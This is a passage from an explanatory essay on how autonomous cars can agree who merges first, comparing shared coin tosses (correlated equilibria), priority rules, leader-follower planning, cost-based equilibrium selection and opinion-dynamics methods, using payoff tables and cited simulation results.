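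Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, model their simulator drivers with beliefs but no equilibrium. Each driver has a definite plan and a probability distribution over where the other car will be, based on that car's current motion. The driver makes a new plan only if the chance that the two cars will overlap exceeds a personal limit. Drivers with a low limit react early and those with a high limit hardly react, so two drivers can respond differently to the same risk. The modelled errors in judging speed also help to break ties.

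The model had 29 collisions in 990 simulated trials, and the human drivers had 28. It also reproduced the typical gaps and the effect of position on who went first. Since the researchers chose ten parameters by hand and fitted the personal limits to these drivers, the match shows that the model can describe their behaviour, but not that it can predict anyone else's.

In one arrangement where the model failed, a simulated driver accelerated, then changed plan and braked, but the other had already started braking in response to the acceleration. Both slowed, and the first car had to stop completely. Human pairs made the same kind of mistake, but they either recovered or collided and never came to a standstill.

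## What can settle the order without a one-shot random draw?

The drivers in the simulator seldom crashed because both could see which car was ahead and usually drew the same conclusion. Software can work the same way. Two cars reliably take opposite roles only if their choices depend on something they share, such as a signal, a rule about their positions, a measure of cost, or a view of each other's motion.

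### A coin that both cars can see

Suppose a roadside transmitter tosses a fair coin as two cars approach and sends both the result. Heads means the ramp car goes and the lane car yields, and tails means the reverse. Exactly one car goes in every encounter, so on the standard table each car gets 10 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 7. If the cars instead draw privately, each with the same probability of going, they can't average more than 3.77.

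The transmitter can't force the cars to obey, but neither car gains by disobeying if the other obeys. Heads and tails each select one of the two pure equilibria, so a car that disobeys alone lowers its payoff from 10 to 1 or from 4 to 0.

Robert Aumann introduced this idea, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. In *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure*, Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026) describe a coordinator who draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows, then privately recommends to each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, once it has its recommendation, expects to gain by doing something else while the others follow theirs. In their example, which is almost the same as the merge, two drivers at an intersection can each go or stop, and a device picks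 each order with probability one half.

On the standard table, the definition reduces to four inequalities. Let C, R, L and S be the probabilities that the device recommends a crash, ramp-first, lane-first and a standoff. The ramp car obeys "go" if 9R ≥ 4C and "yield" if 4L ≥ 9S. The lane car obeys "go" if 9L ≥ 4C and "yield" if 4R ≥ 9S. The coin, with R and L at one half and C and S at zero, satisfies all four strictly. The mixed equilibrium satisfies all four as equalities.

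If a coin decides the order, each car still expects a payoff of 7 and there are still no crashes, even with a crash payoff of −100. The same penalty made two cars that randomized independently yield in 85% of encounters.

The device needs private recommendations to get the best result in Chicken, but not in the merge. In the illustrative Chicken game, where each car gets 8 if both yield, the best device recommends that both yield half the time and each order a quarter of the time, which gives each car an average of 7.5. When one car is told to yield, the probability that the other was told the same is two thirds, so going and yielding are equally good. If the recommendations were public, a car would go whenever both were told to yield. In the merge, a standoff gives each car only 1, so the device never has a reason to recommend one and can announce its result to everybody.

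A traffic light can settle the order, and *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) uses one in a game where two drivers can each cross or wait. The drivers must cross on green and wait on red, so the law, along with the light, determines who goes first.

Im and colleagues study a coordinator that doesn't know the players' payoffs exactly. In their model, an unknown amount shifts each player's gain from disobeying, and the coordinator makes only recommendations that each player will want to follow with a high probability, such as 99%. In the standard table, a car loses 4 points by disobeying "yield" and 9 by disobeying "go". If the coordinator's error about these losses follows a bell curve, it can be 99% sure that the car will obey either recommendation only if the error's standard deviation is below 1.7 points. If the crash payoff is −100, a car loses 104 points by disobeying "yield".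 The weaker incentive is then the 9 points for obeying "go", so the standard deviation can rise to 3.9.

Im and colleagues tested their method on simulated airport queues, with a coordinator recommending which aircraft each airline should release. Once there were nine aircraft, solving the full problem took longer than the four minutes available. When the method mixed only pure equilibria, as the coin does, it finished well within the limit with 14 aircraft.

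### What the radio has to provide

Ramps don't usually have a traffic light, so the result of a coin toss would have to reach the cars by radio. The two companies would have to agree, among other things, on which pair of cars a toss concerns, because on a busy motorway the ramp car has several possible partners. They would also have to agree on what heads and tails mean. "Heads means the ramp car" is enough at a ramp, but two robotaxis that meet head-on in a narrow street would need something like serial numbers to tell them apart.

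The cars need a coin toss that neither of them controls. Without an outside transmitter, the two cars could each pick a secret random bit, exchange encrypted copies, and then reveal the bits, with the ramp car going first if the bits match. Neither car can bias the result, but the car that reveals last learns it first and can stop replying if it has lost.

Suppose a car yields when it hears nothing. The merge then succeeds whenever the car that wins the coin toss gets its message, so if the radio loses 10% of messages, 90% of encounters end in a merge, 10% in a standoff, and none in a crash. With a crash payoff of −100, this rule is in each car's own interest unless the radio loses more than about 84% of messages. With the standard payoffs it isn't, because the other car will go at most half the time, and the best choice for a car that has heard nothing is to go. Yielding on silence also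 rewards a car that cuts the exchange short after losing, since the other car then hears nothing and yields. A roadside transmitter avoids this by announcing the result to both cars at once.

A coin toss at least gives the cars no reason to misreport anything, unlike Sayin and colleagues' intersection manager or any other device that favours the more urgent car.

Wang, Yi and Hong (2024), in *Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Planning at V2I-enabled Intersections based on Correlated Equilibrium*, built a system of this sort, in which cars talk to an intersection manager by radio. Their aim is to stop the cars from computing different equilibria. The system works as follows:

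1. Each car lists possible ways to drive its route, which differ in where it pauses, and sends the list to the manager with a probability for each.
2. The manager finds every square of a coarse map that two cars might occupy at the same time.
3. It adjusts the probabilities to make collisions as unlikely as it can. Each car must score at least as well under the new probabilities as it would by going back to its old ones while the others follow the manager.
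4. Each car draws one option from its new probabilities and smooths it into a path that it can drive.

This is weaker than Aumann's idea in two ways. Step 3 rules out only one kind of disobedience, a return to the car's original preferences. And in step 4 the cars draw separately, without a shared random signal. They avoid each other because the manager has pushed their probabilities far apart. In a simulated crossing where each car had 13 options, the recommendations made one car drive through and the other stop and wait. The manager has in effect picked an order, and its scoring favours the car that is already close to the point of conflict.

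Wang and colleagues tested the manager on miniature cars 30 centimetres long. Two cars crossed in 11.2 seconds and came no closer than 0.43 metres. A planner that seeks a Nash equilibrium without communication took 7.6 seconds, with a smallest gap of 0.36 metres. A cautious planner that forecasts the other car's motion and plans around it took 15.7 seconds. The manager therefore took 29% less time than the cautious planner and kept a smallest gap about a fifth larger than the Nash planner's. Wang and colleagues report only one set of figures for each planner, which is too little to estimate how often any of them would crash.

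### The nearer car goes first

A priority rule such as "the ramp car yields" settles the order immediately, without radio communication or a random draw, because both cars can see which lane ends. Lane-first is an equilibrium, so neither car gains by breaking the rule alone. The biologist John Maynard Smith used the term "uncorrelated asymmetry" for a difference that distinguishes the players without affecting their payoffs, such as which of two animals already holds a territory. The opposite rule would be just as stable, so the companies must all use the same one.

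Under this rule, though, the ramp car always gets the 4 and can freeze in dense traffic. The rule also doesn't help two robotaxis in a narrow street. Designers therefore often use a rule based on measurements, such as "the car nearer to the merge point goes first". This is fairer and usually quicker, but it fails when the cars' measurements disagree.

Suppose each car estimates how far ahead or behind it is, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The chance of a disagreement depends on the nearer car's true lead, compared with the typical error:

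| True lead | Exactly one goes | Both go | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 typical error | 73.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 2 typical errors | 95.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 typical errors | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In an exact tie, the priority rule is the same as uniform play, because sensor noise makes each car equally likely to go or yield. A little way from the tie, the rule works almost perfectly. If the typical error is 20 centimetres and the true lead is equally likely to be anything up to 10 metres either way, the cars disagree in about 1.1% of encounters, and both go in half of those. That is one double Go in about 180 encounters, which is far better than any private draw but still much too many for a road, unless the cars notice in time and brake.

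A safety margin prevents most of the crashes. If a car goes only when it measures a lead of at least twice its typical error, both cars go in 0.05% of exact ties. But both yield in 95.5% of these ties, so the cars need another way to settle close cases.

Qi and colleagues simulated a rule of this kind in the narrow corridor where two vehicles must swap places and one has to pull into a side path. Under the rule, the vehicle farther from the contested stretch gives way. When both vehicles followed it, they succeeded in 76 of 100 runs. They failed when they were almost equally far from the stretch, where noise and delay could make them disagree about which was closer. Most vehicles meeting on a ramp would differ more in distance, so 76% probably underestimates the rule's success rate in merging. Against a vehicle that had already committed to one of the two solutions, the rule succeeded only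 48% to 65% of the time, because it does not account for what the other vehicle is doing.

### Leaders and followers

Another approach is to let one car choose first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader picks an action and a follower then picks its best reply. With the payoffs in the standard table, a ramp car that leads will go, because the lane car then yields and the ramp car gets 10. If the ramp car yielded, the lane car would go and the ramp car would get only 4. If the lane car leads, it goes first instead. Each version has a single solution, so the cars don't have to choose between equilibria.

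But the leader always goes first on this table, so choosing who leads is the same as choosing who goes. If both programs treat their own car as the leader, both go. Lin and Tian write that lane-change models usually assume the car changing lanes commits to a plan and the others adjust. This suits a driver already edging across the line, but other drivers may not share that assumption. Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, object that the Stackelberg order gives one player an unfair advantage and makes one car drive very aggressively and the rest too cautiously.

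A fixed leader also causes problems when it is delayed. In another test by Qi and colleagues, two simulated robot arms had to sort cubes across a shared table. When one arm always took its preferred region and the other gave way, they finished the task in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 without coordination. If the leader couldn't move, the follower kept waiting for it. Two cars could fail in the same way if the leader stopped for a pedestrian.

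### Choosing the order with the lowest total cost

A planner can find every pure equilibrium and pick the one with the lowest total cost across all the vehicles, without naming a leader. *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) does this for a merging car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The car can stay in its lane or aim for one of two gaps in the next lane. While aiming for a gap, it can keep to its lane, change lanes, or probe by moving to a line in between, which shows its intention and draws out a reaction. It plans a sequence of decisions, one per second for five seconds, and a few rules discard sequences that no ordinary driver would follow.

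The planner treats the vehicles in the next lane as one player that can either assert itself or yield. This is reasonable because the merging car deals directly with only one of them at a time, the one behind its chosen gap. For each pair of actions, the planner simulates every vehicle's motion, scores each vehicle on collisions, speed, comfort and lane position, and adds up the scores of the vehicles in the next lane. It then checks every cell of the resulting cost table for equilibria. If it finds several, it takes the one with the lowest total cost. If it finds none, it acts as the follower in a Stackelberg game.

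The merge-or-yield game always has a pure equilibrium, but a game with a larger payoff table may not. Zhang and colleagues prove that one exists under three conditions: the vehicles in the lane do better by asserting themselves than by yielding whenever neither leads to a collision, the merging car does better when they yield, and the merging car thinks it at least 50% likely that they will assert themselves. In this equilibrium, the lane vehicles assert themselves and the merging car adjusts to them. Zhang and colleagues also prove that any equilibrium in which the lane traffic yields is the solution of the Stackelberg game that the merging car leads.

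In 500 simulations for each belief about the other drivers, with varied starting positions and speeds, the planner always found a pure equilibrium. Its choice always matched one of the two Stackelberg solutions, with either the merging car or the lane traffic leading. Choosing an equilibrium therefore still meant choosing a leader, but the planner now did so based on the cost of the outcome, for each car and at each moment.

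They then ran 200 merges at each of two traffic speeds in CARLA, with 100 metres of road to merge in. One comparison planner always treated the merging car as the leader. The other, EPSILON, picked the path that scored best on fixed criteria. Every run either succeeded or ended in a collision.

| Planner | Collisions at 5 m/s | Collisions at 10 m/s | Time to merge at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-cost equilibrium | 1% | 5% | 6.9 s |
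| Merging car always leads | 6% | 11% | 6.9 s |
| EPSILON | 2% | 30% | 6.8 s |

The lowest-cost planner had about half as many collisions as the planner that always led at the higher speed, and it took no longer. That is decent evidence against assuming the other driver will give way. But the other vehicles used a car-following formula that reacted only when the merging car came close to their lane. They didn't solve a game, so the tests don't show whether two cars with this planner would choose the same equilibrium.

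On the standard table, ramp-first and lane-first both have a total payoff of 14, so comparing totals leaves a tie, as payoff dominance and risk dominance did. A program would then take whichever equilibrium it lists first. The planner's belief about the other driver can break the tie. The planner multiplies the cost of each action by the probability that the other driver won't take it, so an expected action has a lower cost. If we turn the standard payoffs into costs by subtracting them from 10, ramp-first stops being an equilibrium once the ramp car is more than 62.5% sure that the lane car will go, leaving only lane-first. At 50%, both are still equilibria.

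Real merges rarely tie exactly. If the ramp car's payoff for waiting is 2 instead of 4, ramp-first totals 14 and lane-first 12, so the rule picks ramp-first. But adding the payoffs makes sense only if both cars measure them on the same scale. Suppose the ramp car's company doubles all its payoffs in the original tied game. Neither car's best replies change, so the equilibria stay the same, but ramp-first now totals 24 and lane-first 18. A company could win merges just by using bigger numbers, so the companies would need a common payoff formula as well as similar measurements.

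Engle and colleagues also choose equilibria by a global cost, and note that if only one equilibrium has the lowest cost, all robots that compute it will choose the same one. They also show how much the choice depends on the cost formula. In a simulated merge across two lanes, they varied the weight on the merging robot's own cost and the penalty for coming close to others, and the same search gave an aggressive merge, an ordinary one, a merge after yielding, or excessive caution. They suggest that an outside arbitrator could set the cost, for instance to settle right of way, and leave a mediator of Aumann's kind to future work.

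### Planning for the other equilibrium

Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2025), in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*, plan for the possibility that the other driver follows a different equilibrium. Their planner computes several equilibria, including the Stackelberg ones, and builds a path with a shared first part that then splits into a branch for each way the other vehicle might behave. The shared part has to be safe in every case. By the time the path splits, the car should have identified which case it is in.

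They tested the branching planner on 100 merges from recorded traffic, each four seconds long. When the other vehicles simply replayed their recorded motion, the branching planner and the earlier lowest-cost planner had no collisions. The other four planners had some, and three of them tended to assume the other vehicle would cooperate. The branching planner generally kept larger safety margins than the lowest-cost planner, but it moved across slightly more slowly because it often began with a probing path.

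In one replayed scene, a vehicle in the lane slowed for a second and then sped up. Every planner shown began the lane change and then aborted it. The two game-based planners that allow for different behaviour got back safely, while a third planner detected the danger too late and hit the other vehicle. The branching planner was further from that vehicle than the lowest-cost planner because it had already planned a way back.

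These tests are harsher than real traffic in one respect, because a replayed vehicle can't react. They are easier in another, because it can't make the same hedging move at the same time. Two branching planners that met in a tie could both probe and both back off, as could two copies of the style-estimating planner. Hedging doesn't settle the order, though it protects each car if they fail to agree on one.

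### Opinions that push each other apart

Qi and colleagues give each car a running number that they call an opinion. A positive opinion means that the car leans towards Go and a negative one that it leans towards Yield. Each car's opinion moves away from the opinion that it infers from the other's motion. Write z₁ and z₂ for the two opinions. They change at these rates:

- Ramp car: −d × z₁ + ρ × tanh(κ(z₁ − z₂))
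- Lane car: −d × z₂ + ρ × tanh(κ(z₂ − z₁))

The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero, which is neutral, at a rate set by d. The second pushes it away from the other car's opinion. The function tanh is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when the input is large, so the push has a maximum strength, ρ. The constant κ sets how sensitive the push is to small differences. In one of their examples, d, ρ and κ are all 3.

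Suppose both opinions are near zero. Since tanh(x) is close to x there, adding and subtracting the two lines gives

- z₁ + z₂ changes at −d(z₁ + z₂), so any leaning that the cars share fades away.
- z₁ − z₂ changes at (2κρ − d)(z₁ − z₂), so any difference between them grows if 2κρ is greater than d.

With all constants at 3, the difference grows at a rate of 15 and the shared leaning shrinks at a rate of 3, so even a small difference pushes the opinions away from neutral. If z₁ is 0.01 and z₂ is −0.01, the ramp car's opinion rises at 0.15 and the lane car's falls equally fast. The condition on 2κρ matters because if ρ is below d/(2κ), which is 0.5 in this example, both opinions return to neutral and the cars never settle on an order.

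The growth stops because the push has a maximum. Once the opinions are far apart, the ramp car's opinion changes at a rate of −3z₁ + 3, which is zero at z₁ = 1. The lane car's opinion settles at −1 in the same way. This state is stable. If a misreading lowers the ramp car's opinion to 0.8, the rate becomes −2.4 + 3 = +0.6, and the opinion climbs back. The only other stable state has the lane car at 1 and the ramp car at −1, and the two states correspond to the two pure equilibria.

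This also explains why a noisy reading does less harm than under a priority rule. A priority rule decides from one measurement, so a small error near the boundary reverses the decision. An opinion builds up over time, so a brief error shifts it without changing which order it settles on, unless the error comes at the very start, when either order would still be fine.

The mathematics resembles that of ramp cars and lane cars that learn separately in self-play, except that the split happens within a single encounter. Hu, Nakamura and colleagues (2023) make the link explicit in *Emergent Coordination through Game-Induced Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics*. They convert opinions into probabilities, with neutral opinions meaning equal odds, and let each agent shift its opinion in the direction that lowers its own expected cost in the game. The strength of this push comes from the game and changes as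 the vehicles move, so nobody has to set it by hand. They simulate two cars choosing between two toll booths, and explain that the method could equally be used to decide which car yields.

### The merging and corridor tests

In the merging test by Qi and colleagues, an action is a speed that the car holds for one decision interval. The method works like this:

1. The planner works out which pairs of speeds would leave a safe gap when the second car reaches the merge point. These are the acceptable outcomes, and they include both orders.
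2. It splits each car's range of speeds in the middle. The fast half counts as Go and the slow half as Yield.
3. It estimates the other car's average speed over a short window and reads its opinion from that.
4. Its own opinion moves in the opposite direction until it settles.
5. It picks the speed closest to the one it would like, among those that are safe against every reasonable speed in the other car's half.

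The other car either drove at a fixed, randomly chosen speed or used the same method as the merging car, starting with a random preference for one role. The merging car merged safely in all 100 trials of each setting. In another run, the other car kept switching between fast and slow, and the merging car kept adjusting and stayed within the safe pairs.

The corridor test compared four kinds of vehicle in every combination, with 100 runs for each. One kind committed in advance to equilibrium A, and another to equilibrium B, which reverses the roles. The third followed the priority rule, and the fourth used opinions. The table shows how often they succeeded.

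| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2: committed to A | Vehicle 2: committed to B | Vehicle 2: priority rule | Vehicle 2: opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to A | 100% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| Committed to B | 0% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Priority rule | 48% | 51% | 76% | 100% |
| Opinions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The zeros show the selection problem clearly, since each vehicle plays its part in a good equilibrium and the pair still fails every time. An opinion-guided vehicle coordinates with either, and also with a copy of itself. This doesn't contradict the proof that identical programs can't take opposite roles, because here each car responds to the other's motion before it commits, and the cars aren't exactly identical in practice. If both opinions started at exactly zero and nothing disturbed them, they would stay there. In these runs each vehicle's random initial preference prevented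 this, and on a road sensor noise would do the same.

So small random differences still determine which car goes first, but unlike a private draw, they do so before either car commits. Each car can see the difference growing in the other's motion, and the opinions turn it into an order that both accept. If neither car has a systematic preference, each should go first about half the time and expect a payoff of about 7 on the standard table. A shared coin gives the same expected payoff but requires a transmitter.

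### What the opinion method assumes

The guarantee holds for two vehicles and a choice between two options. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that with more than two vehicles, the opinions may not settle into compatible roles. They simulated ten vehicles in a space like a car park, and all reached their goals, but the simulation assumed that each vehicle met at most one other at a time.

Both vehicles also need the same set of acceptable outcomes, which the paper compares to the traffic conventions that drivers learn from experience. The other car must be willing to take part in one of those outcomes, and its motion must show which one. Speed is an ambiguous clue, because a car may slow to yield or because there is a queue ahead.

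The opinions also have to settle while the situation on the road stays roughly the same. With the constants above, a difference of a thousandth grows to full size in about half a time unit, but the process is much slower if ρ is only just above its threshold. The merging test let the cars change speed instantly, which real cars can't do. All the results come from simulation, so nobody has shown yet that the opinions settle fast enough on a real ramp.

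A rival company could also exploit the method by making cars that always go. An opinion-guided car gives way to a car that is clearly not going to yield, so on the standard table the car that always goes gets 10 and the opinion-guided car gets 4. Two opinion-guided cars get about 7 each, and two cars that always go crash. The companies are therefore playing a game of Chicken when they choose their software. With a crash payoff of −100, about 2.8% of cars always go in the mixed equilibrium of that game, which would mean a crash in about 0.08% of encounters and a completed merge in all the others. Companies don't have this incentive with the shared coin. A car that always goes would crash into a coin-following car half the time, so even with the standard table's mild crash payoff it would average 5 instead of 7.
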